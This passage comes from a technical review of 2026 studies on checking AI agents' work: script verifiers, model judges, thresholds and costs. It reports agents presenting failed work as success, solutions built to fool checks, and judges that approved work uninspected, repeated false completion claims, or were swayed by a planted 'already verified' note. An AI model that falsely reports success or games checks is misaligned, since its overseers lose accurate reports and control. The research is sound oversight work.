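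Scaling each row up to all its episodes gives a rough estimate of the error rates. The program checks withheld about 24% of correct episodes and the judge about 17%, while each caught about 99% of invalid ones. Accepting an episode if either grader accepted it would withhold only about 13% of correct episodes and still catch more than 98% of invalid ones. These estimates are fragile, because more than half of each grader's estimated wrongful rejections come from scaling up three correct episodes that neither grader accepted.

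This strictness did not show up when Pham-Dinh and colleagues first tested both graders on 549 easier cases made from human demonstrations. The program checks were 98.9% accurate, but they had left out 119 recordings that the program checks rejected. This was reasonable, since some of those recordings were incomplete or predated a change to the task. However, every remaining demonstration then passed the checks by construction, so the test could not show how often the checks reject correct work.

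### Scripts that reject everything

Writing a script by hand for each task takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 19 models write such scripts. Its 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench. For each task, a model receives the description and access to the environment, then writes one script that it cannot change afterwards. The script then checks prepared solutions that the model has never seen.

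Of the 4,993 prepared solutions, 1,566 are correct. The correct ones include one reference solution per task, versions of it with superficial changes, and solutions that take a different route. The incorrect ones include unfinished work, results with one wrong value, work with unwanted side effects, and deliberate attempts to fool the script. Yin and colleagues checked the labels by running each benchmark's original check on every case, and removed 45 tasks whose original checks were faulty.

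The main score averages over tasks and is

$$\text{score} = \text{share of incorrect solutions rejected} + \text{share of correct solutions accepted} - 100,$$

with both shares in percent. If every script returns a verdict, this equals the catch rate minus the wrongful withholding rate. A script that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Missing verdicts count as errors, so the third column below includes correct solutions on which the script crashed or ran out of time.

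| Model that wrote the scripts | Incorrect solutions rejected | Correct solutions not accepted | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 32.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 32.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.2% | 29.8% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 43.2% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 47.6% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 89.5% | 78.9% | 10.6 |

The first row is the highest score of the 19 models and the last is the lowest. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. The average model's scripts accepted the smallest share of correct solutions, 28%, on tasks that depend on the final state of an environment, such as those from τ²-bench. They accepted 40% on programming tasks and 79% on tasks that require only the right tool calls.

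Most of these wrongful rejections (between 87.9% and 96.0% in records for nine of the models) came from scripts that rejected every solution they checked. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a typical script performs, because many scripts work well and some are completely broken.

In one set of 222 GPT-6 Astra scripts, 75 rejected everything, and these accounted for 551 of the 587 wrongful rejections. Discarding those 75 scripts would leave 36 wrongful rejections among 1,015 correct solutions, so the wrongful rejection rate would fall from 37% to under 4%. The catch rate would fall only from 95% to about 92%.

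A single known correct solution is enough to find scripts that reject everything, because they reject it too. In the main results, between 44 and 159 of each model's 222 scripts rejected the reference solution. A shop does not have the correct outcome for a new order, but it could write one script for each kind of request and test it on past orders that its staff resolved correctly. Any kind of request for which no script passes this test would need another kind of verifier.

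The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the concentration. About two-thirds of the correct solutions are the reference solution or superficial variations of it, and a script that rejects one of them will often reject them all. Real agents' correct solutions may vary more. The GPT-6 Astra scripts in the main results accepted 69% of reference solutions but only 57% of solutions that took a different route. The two groups are distributed differently across the tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, a script that accepts the reference solution may reject other valid solutions.

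### Where the excess strictness comes from

Yin and colleagues read the code of selected GPT-6 Astra scripts and found 16 with a condition that the task did not justify. In a banking task, a script listed the tools an agent was allowed to use but omitted one that only looks up past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that tool, so the script rejected them. In a retail task, a script had to find the order that contained three office items. Its list of office words included "keyboard" and "chair" but not "headphones", so it found only two items and rejected every correct solution.

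The models had tested their scripts before submitting them, but the tests relied on the same assumptions as the scripts. For half of the 16 scripts, the model tried only solutions that the unjustified condition happened to allow. For the other half, it submitted the script without ever seeing a correct solution pass. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a useful test changes something the task leaves open, for example by adding an extra read or omitting an optional value.

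Higher reasoning effort did not solve the problem. It changed GPT-6 Astra's score by +0.5 points in one agent harness and −1.3 in another. The model could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, and at high effort it often used all 20 runs to explore. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks in one harness, it ran out before writing the first version of the script.

One retail task, an exchange of earbuds, shows what a successful run can contribute. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checking script for it in each of two harnesses. In one, it wrote down the exchange it expected to be correct but never managed to carry it out, and the script rejected all nine correct solutions. In the other, it carried out the exchange in a test environment and saved the resulting state for comparison, and the script accepted all nine. Both scripts rejected all eight incorrect solutions. The harnesses differ in other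 ways, so the example does not prove that the test run made the difference.

Models also write scripts that are too loose. In a task to change the location in a user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8's script checked the new location but did not properly check that the name and email had stayed the same. It accepted all six correct solutions and 12 of the 18 incorrect ones. Kimi K3's script also checked the other fields and accepted only two incorrect solutions. Failing to check the other fields is the same mistake as looking at only one of Mei's orders. Exposing it takes a test case with an unwanted change, because a script with this flaw can still accept a known correct solution.

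### Writing a check without a reference answer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to prevent these errors while a model writes the script. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to an ordinary coding agent called OpenCode:

- A list of the evidence that the script will receive, such as the messages and the database before and after the episode. If the database can settle a question, the script must follow it and ignore what the agent claimed. If nothing in the list can settle a requirement, the script must leave it unchecked.
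- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law, banking and airlines, for requirements that the task description does not mention. The model looks up only the rules that apply.
- Nine principles for writing the script. It should judge results and not the method, reject runs that do nothing or only claim success, and use the loosest comparison that still separates correct work from incorrect work.

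The model writes the script without access to a reference answer or any attempt at the task. A program then checks that the script loads or runs and, on some benchmarks, that it rejects an untouched environment. If either check fails, the model gets one chance to rewrite the script. The program cannot check that the script accepts correct work, because it has no correct solution to try.

An airline task shows how the library can help. A customer with silver membership wants to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy flight. The airline's policy gives her one free bag, but the model that writes the script does not see the policy. An ordinary coding agent looked at existing basic-economy bookings, found that none included a bag, and wrote a script that required zero bags, so it rejected a correct booking. With the three additions, the same agent found a library rule that linked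 the allowance to membership, concluded that the booking should include one bag, and accepted it. The rule came from another τ²-bench task. A company could give the model the actual policy, which would be more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven coding agents that received only the basic instructions. All of them used the same model, GLM-5.2. The results are Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error:

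| Tasks | Veritas | OpenCode alone | Best of the seven agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench (58) | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming (138) | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench, command line (33) | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing (39) | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Veritas came first on all four, but its lead over the best ordinary agent was only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of the same setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.04 for one configuration and 0.08 for another, so the lead could be due to chance. Its 0.22 improvement over OpenCode alone on τ²-bench is much larger than this variation. With other models, Veritas beat the vendor's own coding agent for Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lost to it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

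On τ²-bench, removing the nine principles lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250, well below OpenCode alone. The model still had the evidence list and the rule library, and it used them to write more assertions, which rejected more correct work. Extra information about a task can therefore make a script worse if the model turns all of it into requirements.

Even with the principles, the scripts' main error was still being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas scripts rejected 97% of runs that did nothing and 89% of the incorrect results made by cutting short or damaging a correct solution, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of 189 cases lacked a verdict.

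The τ²-bench result is probably better than a real shop should expect. Zhang and colleagues had used those tasks while designing Veritas, and the model received the task author's note on what each task was meant to test. The incorrect episodes were also fairly easy to recognise. For each task, they were an empty run, an agent's run with its last database change removed, and any agent runs that had failed on their own. Few would resemble the lamp exchange, where every step is present and only the item is wrong.

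## Choice of model, threshold and number of verdicts

A script returns pass or fail directly, but a model can also state how likely it is that an episode is correct. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the program accepts every episode that scores at or above it. With score $s$ and threshold $t$, the two main rates are

$$\text{catch rate} = P(s < t \mid \text{invalid}), \qquad \text{wrongful withholding rate} = P(s < t \mid \text{correct}).$$

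Raising the threshold can only add rejections, so the share of invalid work caught and the share of correct work withheld can only rise or stay the same. It does not change the model's ability to tell invalid work from correct work.

### One threshold, eighteen judges

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had 18 judges score 292 web-browsing episodes from AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled collection by Lù and colleagues. Each judge received the goal, the agent's steps with its reasoning cut to 400 characters, and the text of the final page, but no screenshots. Fourteen judges are decision models, which answer fixed questions with a probability and write no text. The other four are generative models that write down a probability. One of the decision models, Kev-4B, is small enough to run on a laptop.

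The published recall figures fit 92 correct and 200 invalid episodes. With those counts, precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5 convert as follows:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Correct work withheld | Invalid work accepted | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kev-4B | 65% | 88% | 11 (12%) | 43 (22%) | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77% | 71% | 27 (29%) | 19 (10%) | 0.921 |
| Jev 1.14 | 88% | 53% | 43 (47%) | 7 (4%) | 0.895 |
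| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77% | 63% | 34 (37%) | 17 (9%) | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 81% | 65% | 32 (35%) | 14 (7%) | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 89% | 54% | 42 (46%) | 6 (3%) | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 35% | 60 (65%) | 4 (2%) | 0.874 |

The first three are decision models. Kev-4B would release 81 correct results and 43 wrong ones, while Haiku would release only 32 correct results and 4 wrong ones.

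Kev-4B and Haiku have almost the same AUROC, which depends only on how a judge ranks the episodes, not on the threshold. They therefore rank the episodes about equally well and differ mainly in where 0.5 falls on their scales. Across all 18 judges, AUROC ranges only from 0.870 to 0.933, while the share of correct work withheld ranges from 11% to 65%. On these episodes, the choice of threshold affects the errors more than the choice of judge.

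The choice of judge still matters, especially for a strict gate. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29%, which corresponds to accepting 27 of the 92 correct episodes and 6 invalid ones. Opus also accepts 6 invalid episodes in the table, but it accepts 50 correct ones, 23 more than Kev-4B, with an AUROC 0.046 higher. Kev-4B had the highest F1 of all 18 judges at the original threshold, so choosing by F1 would have favoured a model that is clearly worse than Opus at separating correct work from invalid work.

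These AUROCs are far higher than those of Advani's judges, none of which exceeded 0.65 on customer-service tasks. Advani tested only failures that the agent had presented as successes, whereas the web collection includes every kind of failure. Many of the failures in the web collection, such as runs in which the agent keeps repeating the same actions, are probably easier to spot. The web results are therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would detect a confident but false claim of success.

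A threshold of 0.5 can stop a judge from flagging anything. When asked about unwanted side effects, Kev-4B never gave a probability above 0.425, so at 0.5 it missed all 19 episodes with side effects, even though its scores separated them from the other episodes somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.617). Choosing a sensible threshold requires labelled episodes like those the verifier will judge and an estimate of how harmful each type of error is. The next section derives the threshold that minimises the expected loss.

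### Finer scores

A judge that scores work from 1 to 6 offers few thresholds and gives many episodes the same score. Subramanian also had the generative judges pick the best of 16 answers to the same question. When they scored from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers tied for the top score, depending on the judge. When they scored from 1 to 100, an average of 2 to 4 tied, and Opus picked a correct answer 91% of the time, up from 67%.

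Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, obtain finer scores from a scale with only 20 levels. Their prompt shows a model the task, one criterion and two attempts, and asks it to score both. Letters stand for the levels, so each score is a single token. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. An ordinary judge keeps only the score that comes out. LLM-as-a-Verifier reads the probabilities of all 20 levels and takes the weighted average:

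$$\bar{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} i \cdot p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability of level $i$. It repeats this for each criterion, and several times if required. The final score is the mean of all these averages.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 15 for each of two attempts. For the first attempt, it assigns another 30% to 18 and 10% to 10, for an average of 15.4. For the second, it assigns 30% to 8 and 10% to 18, for an average of 13.2. An ordinary judge that writes the most likely score would give both attempts 15, although the model assigns more probability to a low score for the second.

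Such ties occurred in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues measured how often their method gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a sample of 200 attempts:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
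| From 1 criterion to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The improvements are modest. Even with three criteria, the verifier still ranked more than one pair in five the wrong way round.

These figures cannot be converted into a catch rate, because ranking two attempts at the same task is easier than deciding whether to accept one. A verifier's tendency to score some tasks higher than others doesn't affect ranking within a task, but a threshold has to work across all tasks. Suppose a verifier gives the correct attempt 0.9 and the failed one 0.8 on an easy task, and 0.5 and 0.4 on a harder one. It ranks both pairs correctly. But a threshold low enough to accept both correct attempts also accepts the failed attempt at the easy task, and a threshold high enough to reject both failed attempts withholds the correct attempt at the harder task.

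Ranking also always produces a winner, even if every attempt has failed, so coming first does not show that an attempt is correct. Choosing attempts by rank solved 86.5% of the tasks in the second version of Terminal-Bench, and in the other 13.5% the method picked an attempt that had failed. Ranking requires several attempts at the same task, but an agent in a live shop cannot file Mei's exchange five times and keep the best one.

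### A gate that lets half the failures through

The generative judges in the web test accepted little bad work but withheld a lot of good work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *TeamBench*, a benchmark that divides each task among three agents with separate permissions. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor does the work from a short brief, and a verifier gives the final verdict. The verifier can read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but cannot run commands or edit the work.

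The experiment assigned three models to the three roles in all 27 possible ways and ran each team three times on 25 tasks. This gave 2,025 runs, of which 1,083 have both a verdict and a result from the hidden tests. Each model was the verifier in 675 runs:

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | Failing work accepted | Valid work rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
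| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All | 1,083 | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

Gemini 3 Flash accepted 77% of failing work and 81% of valid work, so its verdicts barely distinguished valid work from failing work. Haiku also often accepted failing work, but it never rejected valid work, so all its rejections were correct. Kim and colleagues read the 384 wrong acceptances and found that Haiku often approved work without inspecting the evidence, while Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that the task was complete.

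The 49.4% may overstate how lenient the models are. The verifier could send work back to the executor, so it does not meet the strict definition of read-only. Runs in which the verifier found a fault and the executor repaired it do not count as failures, so the remaining failures are the harder ones to catch. Some hidden tests may also be wrong. On tasks that passed an audit of their tests, the verifiers accepted 38.7% of failing work.

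The 942 runs without a verdict are a larger problem. They ended in software errors or timeouts, or before the verifier had finished. By subtraction, they make up 18% of the runs with GPT-5.4 Mini as verifier, 51% of those with Haiku and 71% of those with Gemini. Treating missing verdicts as rejections lowers the share of failing work accepted to 22.3%. That calculation counts all 942 runs as failing work, so it leaves out any valid work among them that a strict gate would have withheld. If missing verdicts count as verifier failures along with the 404 wrong verdicts, the failure rate is 66.5% of runs. Anyone who deploys a verifier has to decide in advance how to handle missing verdicts, and at these rates that decision can matter more than the threshold.

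Human verifiers were no stricter. In 11 sessions with human teams, the verifier approved every submission, although none passed all the hidden tests. A few submissions may have been correct, because the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests when scoring them.

A model's strictness also depends on what it is asked to do. In a separate audit, Kim and colleagues gave the same three models the requirements, a summary of the files and the team verifier's verdict for 285 runs, of which about 14% had passed the hidden tests. Haiku accepted 11% of all runs and GPT-5.4 Mini 10%, both far below the shares of failing work they had accepted as team members. The samples differ, but the drop is so large that the prompt and evidence probably account for much of it. A developer who changes the prompt or the evidence should measure the error rates again.

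### The agent's own model or another

An agent usually checks its own work before it stops, while it can still run commands and make repairs. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well this works for ten command-line agents. In each episode, model judges found the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution and recorded what its later checks concluded. The researchers then replayed the episode up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests.

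The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. On average, they detected 61% of incorrect solutions and passed 90% of correct ones. Their error reports were right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were correct, partly because so many first solutions were wrong.

The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected. So out of 100 incorrect solutions, about 39 go unnoticed and another 31 remain wrong after a failed repair. More than half of these 70 failures have already passed a check by the agent's own model. If the same model verifies them again after the episode, it is likely to repeat the misunderstandings that caused many of them. For example, if it wrongly treats basic-economy fares as including no free bags, it will approve a booking that has none.

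Using a different model as the verifier could help, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Kim and colleagues had every model verify work by every other model, but published the errors for each verifier rather than for each pair of models, so their figures do not show whether a model is more lenient towards its own work. The most successful of the 27 teams used Haiku as both executor and verifier. This is only weak evidence that sharing a model does no harm, because the teams' ranking changed considerably between sets of runs.

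The other model also needs to resist confident claims. Subramanian took pairs of answers and added a note to the wrong one that it had been checked against the reference solution and found correct. All judges had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts by the four larger generative judges, but 77% of those by the small Qwen3.5-4B. Among decision models, it reversed none for DReX-Max and 49% for Mercury-Decide, although the two are similarly accurate without the note. An agent's closing message can contain a similar claim, so this test is worth running before choosing a verifier.

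### Combining two verdicts

Suppose two checks each have the retail verifier's catch rate of 61% and wrongful withholding rate of 17%, and their errors are independent. If either check can reject an episode, an invalid one gets through only if both miss it, so the combined rates are

$$1 - 0.39^2 \approx 85\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.83^2 \approx 31\%.$$

If both must reject it, the rates are

$$0.61^2 \approx 37\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.17^2 \approx 3\%.$$

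Under the first rule, the second check catches 24 more of every 100 invalid episodes and withholds 14 more of every 100 correct ones. This is a worse ratio than that of the first check, which catches 61 of every 100 invalid episodes and withholds 17 of every 100 correct ones.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' rejections of invalid episodes, both reject the same invalid episode with probability

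$$c^2 + \rho\,c(1-c),$$

where $c$ is the catch rate of each check. The same formula applies to correct episodes, with the wrongful withholding rate in place of $c$. If the correlation is the same for both kinds of episode, the results are:

| Correlation | Either can reject: caught | Either can reject: wrongly withheld | Both must reject: caught | Both must reject: wrongly withheld |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
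| 0 | 85% | 31% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 24% | 49% | 10% |
| 1 | 61% | 17% | 61% | 17% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the additional catches from 24 to 12. Even unrelated models can be this correlated, because some failures are easier to see than others. Suppose half of the invalid episodes are obvious and each check catches 95% of them, while the other half are convincing and each check catches 27%. Each check still catches 61% overall. Even if the checks err independently within each half, they catch only 73% together, because they tend to miss the same convincing failures.

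Letting either of two checks reject an episode works worst when both miss exactly the same invalid episodes but object to correct ones independently. Adding the second check then leaves the catch rate at 61% and raises wrongful withholding to 31%.

Repeated verdicts from one model add almost no catches. Subramanian sent the same 50 questions twice to each of five decision models, and four of the models gave the same answers both times. Asking Kev-4B three paraphrased questions instead of one did not consistently help either. Generative judges vary more, but averaging 16 evaluations in LLM-as-a-Verifier raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 such evaluations would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the errors recurred with every repeat.

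Asking a model different questions about the same answers can improve accuracy more than repeating one question. Subramanian combined Kev-4B's direct comparison of two answers with separate scores and a checklist for each answer. Accuracy rose from 72% to 77% on LLMBar, which tests judgements of whether answers follow instructions, but stayed at 67% on JudgeBench, which tests judgements of correctness.

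On the simulated websites of Pham-Dinh and colleagues, the program checks withheld about 24% of correct episodes and the model judge withheld about 17%. If their errors were independent, both would have rejected about 4% of correct episodes, but the estimate from the audit is 13%. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between their errors, even though they are different kinds of verifier. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends mainly on three audited episodes.

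Without access to the test results, the judges in the *TeamBench* audit agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 to 0.27 for each pair. This may mean that they are more independent, but it can also mean that they are poor judges. Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini matched the hidden tests on 82% and 83% of runs, whereas rejecting every run would have matched on 86%. Combining two checks that are close to guessing achieves little, even though they are nearly independent.

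A second model need not examine every case. In another experiment with pairs of answers, Subramanian had Jev judge first and sent Opus only the cases in which Jev had low confidence. On LLMBar, sending 10% of cases to Opus raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90.7%, close to the 91.7% that Opus achieved alone. On JudgeBench, 60% of cases had to go to Opus to reach 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

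This depends on the first model having low confidence when it is wrong, and on a suitable threshold for passing cases on. For a third benchmark, RewardBench 2, the threshold came from a small practice sample and was too low. Jev passed no cases on, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, whereas Opus would have reached 90.5%. Subramanian concludes that setting the threshold takes a few hundred labelled examples from the tasks in question.

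## What a check costs and when it pays

Even an accurate verifier is not worth running if the mistakes it prevents do little harm or the correct work it withholds is valuable. The harm from those mistakes and the value of that work also determine how strict the verifier should be.

### The decision rule

Suppose a company can either release every result that its agent presents as finished or release only those that a verifier accepts. The better policy depends on six quantities:

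- $p$: the share of these results that are invalid
- $c$: the catch rate
- $w$: the wrongful withholding rate
- $L$: the loss from a false pass, minus the cost of dealing with the same result after a rejection
- $W$: the loss from withholding a correct result
- $k$: the price of one check

The verifier saves $L$ in a share $pc$ of cases, loses $W$ in a share $(1-p)w$, and costs $k$ every time. It therefore pays if

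$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,w\,W + k.$$

When the check itself costs almost nothing, the verifier is worth using if $L/W$ is greater than the number of correct results it withholds for each invalid one it catches. In the invented batch of 100 tasks, that number is 9/30, or 0.3.

The best threshold follows from the same losses. Suppose the verifier gives a probability $s$ that a result is correct, and these probabilities are accurate, so that 80% of the results scored 0.8 are correct. Releasing the result has an expected loss of $(1-s)L$, and withholding it has an expected loss of $sW$. Releasing is better if

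$$s \ge \frac{L}{L+W}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if passing invalid work is as harmful as withholding correct work, 0.91 if it is ten times as harmful, and 0.09 if it is a tenth as harmful. The price of the check doesn't affect the threshold because the company has already paid it by the time it sees the score.

Many verifiers' scores are not accurate probabilities, so a developer with enough labelled episodes can instead try each threshold and choose the one with the lowest total loss. The same calculation helps choose between judges. Seven judges of web-browsing episodes were compared earlier at a threshold of 0.5. Of these, Kev-4B has the lowest loss if withholding a correct result is ten times as harmful as a false pass. If a false pass is ten times as harmful as withholding a correct result, Kev-4B has the highest loss and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest.

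### False passes at $2 and $200

In their τ²-bench study, Zhang and colleagues calculate the value of each harness compared with the plain agent as

$$\text{value} = V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C,$$

where $V$ is the value of a success, $\Delta P$ the increase in the success rate, $\Delta F$ the reduction in the false-pass rate and $\Delta C$ the additional running cost. They average the results over success values of $1, $5 and $20, and give each of the six models equal weight. The table shows the value per episode on retail tasks that change the database.

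| Harness | False pass costs $2 | False pass costs $200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prewritten plan | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Verifier | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Verifier, with $\Delta P$ set to zero | $0.96 | $96.75 |
| Full stack | $0.55 | $99.20 |

The third row is fairer for the verifier, which cannot change how often the agent succeeds. When false passes cost little, the plan is worth the most because it helps the agent complete more tasks. Value rises linearly with $L$, so the published amounts also show where the ranking changes. Using the third row, the verifier becomes worth more than the plan at a loss of about $5.20 per false pass, and the full stack becomes worth more than the verifier at about $31.

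The formula has no charge for withheld correct work. It counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier withheld it and the customer received nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this cost needs separate accounting, but do not estimate it. Their published counts allow a rough correction. In 229 episodes, the verifier caught 83 invalid results and withheld 16 correct ones, so if a withheld result loses its full value, the verifier's value per episode is

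$$\frac{83L - 16V}{229} - k.$$

The amounts below are calculated from this formula, not taken from the study. They leave out $k$, which was $0.0079 in the study.

| Value of a correct result | False pass costs $2 | False pass costs $200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No charge for withholding it | $0.72 | $72.49 |
| $1 | $0.66 | $72.42 |
| $5 | $0.38 | $72.14 |
| $20 | −$0.67 | $71.09 |

The figures in the first row are lower than the study's $0.96 and $96.75 mainly because the pooled counts give more weight to models with more episodes. The verifier breaks even when a false pass costs 16/83 (about 0.19) times as much as a withheld success, which is $3.86 if a withheld success costs $20. If a false pass costs $2 and a withheld success still costs $20, using the verifier loses about $0.67 per episode.

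If a false pass costs $200 and a correct result is worth $20, using the verifier is much better than releasing everything but worse than releasing nothing. The verifier accepted 76 correct results and 48 invalid ones. Releasing them gains $1,520 and loses $9,600, an average net loss of about $35 for each of the 229 episodes, so a shop would do better without the agent. For this mixture of agents, the verifier beats both alternatives only if a false pass costs between 0.19 and 1.58 times as much as a correct result is worth.

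### When the agent improves

These agents were right only 40% of the time. If an agent succeeded in 90% of episodes and the verifier still caught 61% of invalid results and withheld 17% of correct ones, then in every 100 episodes it would catch about 6 of the 10 invalid results and withhold about 16 of the 90 correct ones. Only about 28% of its rejections would be right.

The next table applies the same error rates to different agents. It assumes that every episode ends with a completion claim and leaves out the price of the check. The last two columns give the cost of a false pass as a multiple of the value of a correct result.

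| Agent's success rate | Rejections per 100 episodes | Rejections that are right | Verifier beats releasing everything above | Releasing nothing is better above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 35 | 70% | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 26 | 47% | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 22 | 28% | 2.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 20 | 15% | 5.5 | 40 |

A verifier that saved a shop money may therefore lose money after the shop upgrades its agent. To keep the break-even point at 0.19 with a 90% agent and the same catch rate, the verifier would have to withhold no more than about 1.3% of correct results. The catch rate may also be lower for a better agent, as it was for the two DeepSeek models on the retail tasks.

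Probability scores need recalibrating after an agent upgrade too. Suppose a developer calibrated a verifier on an agent that was right half the time, and the upgraded agent is right 90% of the time. The odds of success before any check rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so if the evidence is otherwise the same, a result that scores 0.5 is now 90% likely to be correct. A threshold of 0.5 on the old scale would withhold many results that the company should release.

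### Prices per check

The prices of checks differ by several orders of magnitude. The table shows this range using approximate amounts per episode, but the studies used very different tasks, so it does not rank the methods. The dollar figure for the eight-message check is the earlier estimate based on its token use, not the published $0.0079.

| Check | Tokens | Money | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
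| Decision trees on word counts (Advani) | none | – | 0.001 s |
| Judge that reads the transcript (Advani) | – | – | 4 s |
| Eight-message check (Zhang and colleagues) | 400–800 | $0.0003 | – |
| VeriCUA on a live machine (Sun and colleagues) | 39,200 | – | 97 s |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Luna (Sanayei and colleagues) | – | $0.08 | – |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol (Sanayei and colleagues) | 670,000 | $2.98 | – |

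The company pays for every check but benefits only when one catches invalid work. If the agent's work is valid in 90% of episodes, even a perfect verifier catches only one invalid result in ten episodes. At Sauron's prices, each catch would cost about $0.78 with Luna and $29.80 with Sol, so Sol is worth using only if a false pass costs at least $29.80. The eight-message check has a negligible price, so whether it is worth running depends on its wrongful rejections.

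*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the overhead of a memory system in which a verifier decides which lessons from earlier tasks are reliable enough for an agent to keep. The system adds 1,000 to 2,500 tokens and 5.1 to 15.0 seconds per task. These are net figures, because the lessons also shorten later runs, so the verifier calls alone may use more of both. The verifier judged whether the agent had completed its task with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 88.1%, and it accepted 9.3% of failures. Those figures suggest that it rejected about 15% of successes, if both average the cases in the same way.

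Much of the cost of grading with a detailed rubric comes from sending the same work to the model repeatedly. In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 40 legal tasks with 2,348 criteria, an average of 59 per task. A judge that checks one criterion per call receives the agent's work about 59 times per task. Checking all the criteria in one call made the same model about ten times cheaper, but its verdicts agreed less often with the reference.

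That reference was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checking each criterion separately. The test comes from LangChain, which sells software for developing agents, and Harvey, which sells AI for lawyers. The table shows how often two cheaper judges passed a criterion that Opus had failed:

| Judge | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
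| DeepSeek V4 Flash, revised prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |

Trivedy and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek costs 60 to 1,000 times less than the leading models at scale, so a judge can be cheap without being as lenient as Haiku. They revised DeepSeek's prompt to reduce false passes, but do not say how many more acceptable criteria it then failed. Without that rate, readers cannot use the decision rule to tell whether the new prompt is an improvement. GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on only 95.7% of criteria, so some of the cheaper judges' "errors" may be cases where Opus was wrong.

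### Cheap first, expensive when in doubt

When a cheap verifier passes only doubtful cases to an expensive one, as Jev did with Opus, the losses $L$ and $W$ determine what counts as doubtful. If the cheap verifier gives a result a probability $s$ of being correct, the expected loss from deciding immediately is the smaller of $(1-s)L$ and $sW$. A second verifier that never erred would remove that loss at a price of $k_2$, so it would be worth calling when

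$$\frac{k_2}{W} < s < 1 - \frac{k_2}{L}.$$

If either error costs $20, a perfect second check priced at $2.98 is worth buying for scores between 0.15 and 0.85. At eight cents, the check is worth buying for almost every result, so an elaborate system for choosing which results to check would save little. If a false pass costs only $2, the $2.98 check is never worth buying. A real second verifier makes mistakes, which narrows the range of scores that justify a check.

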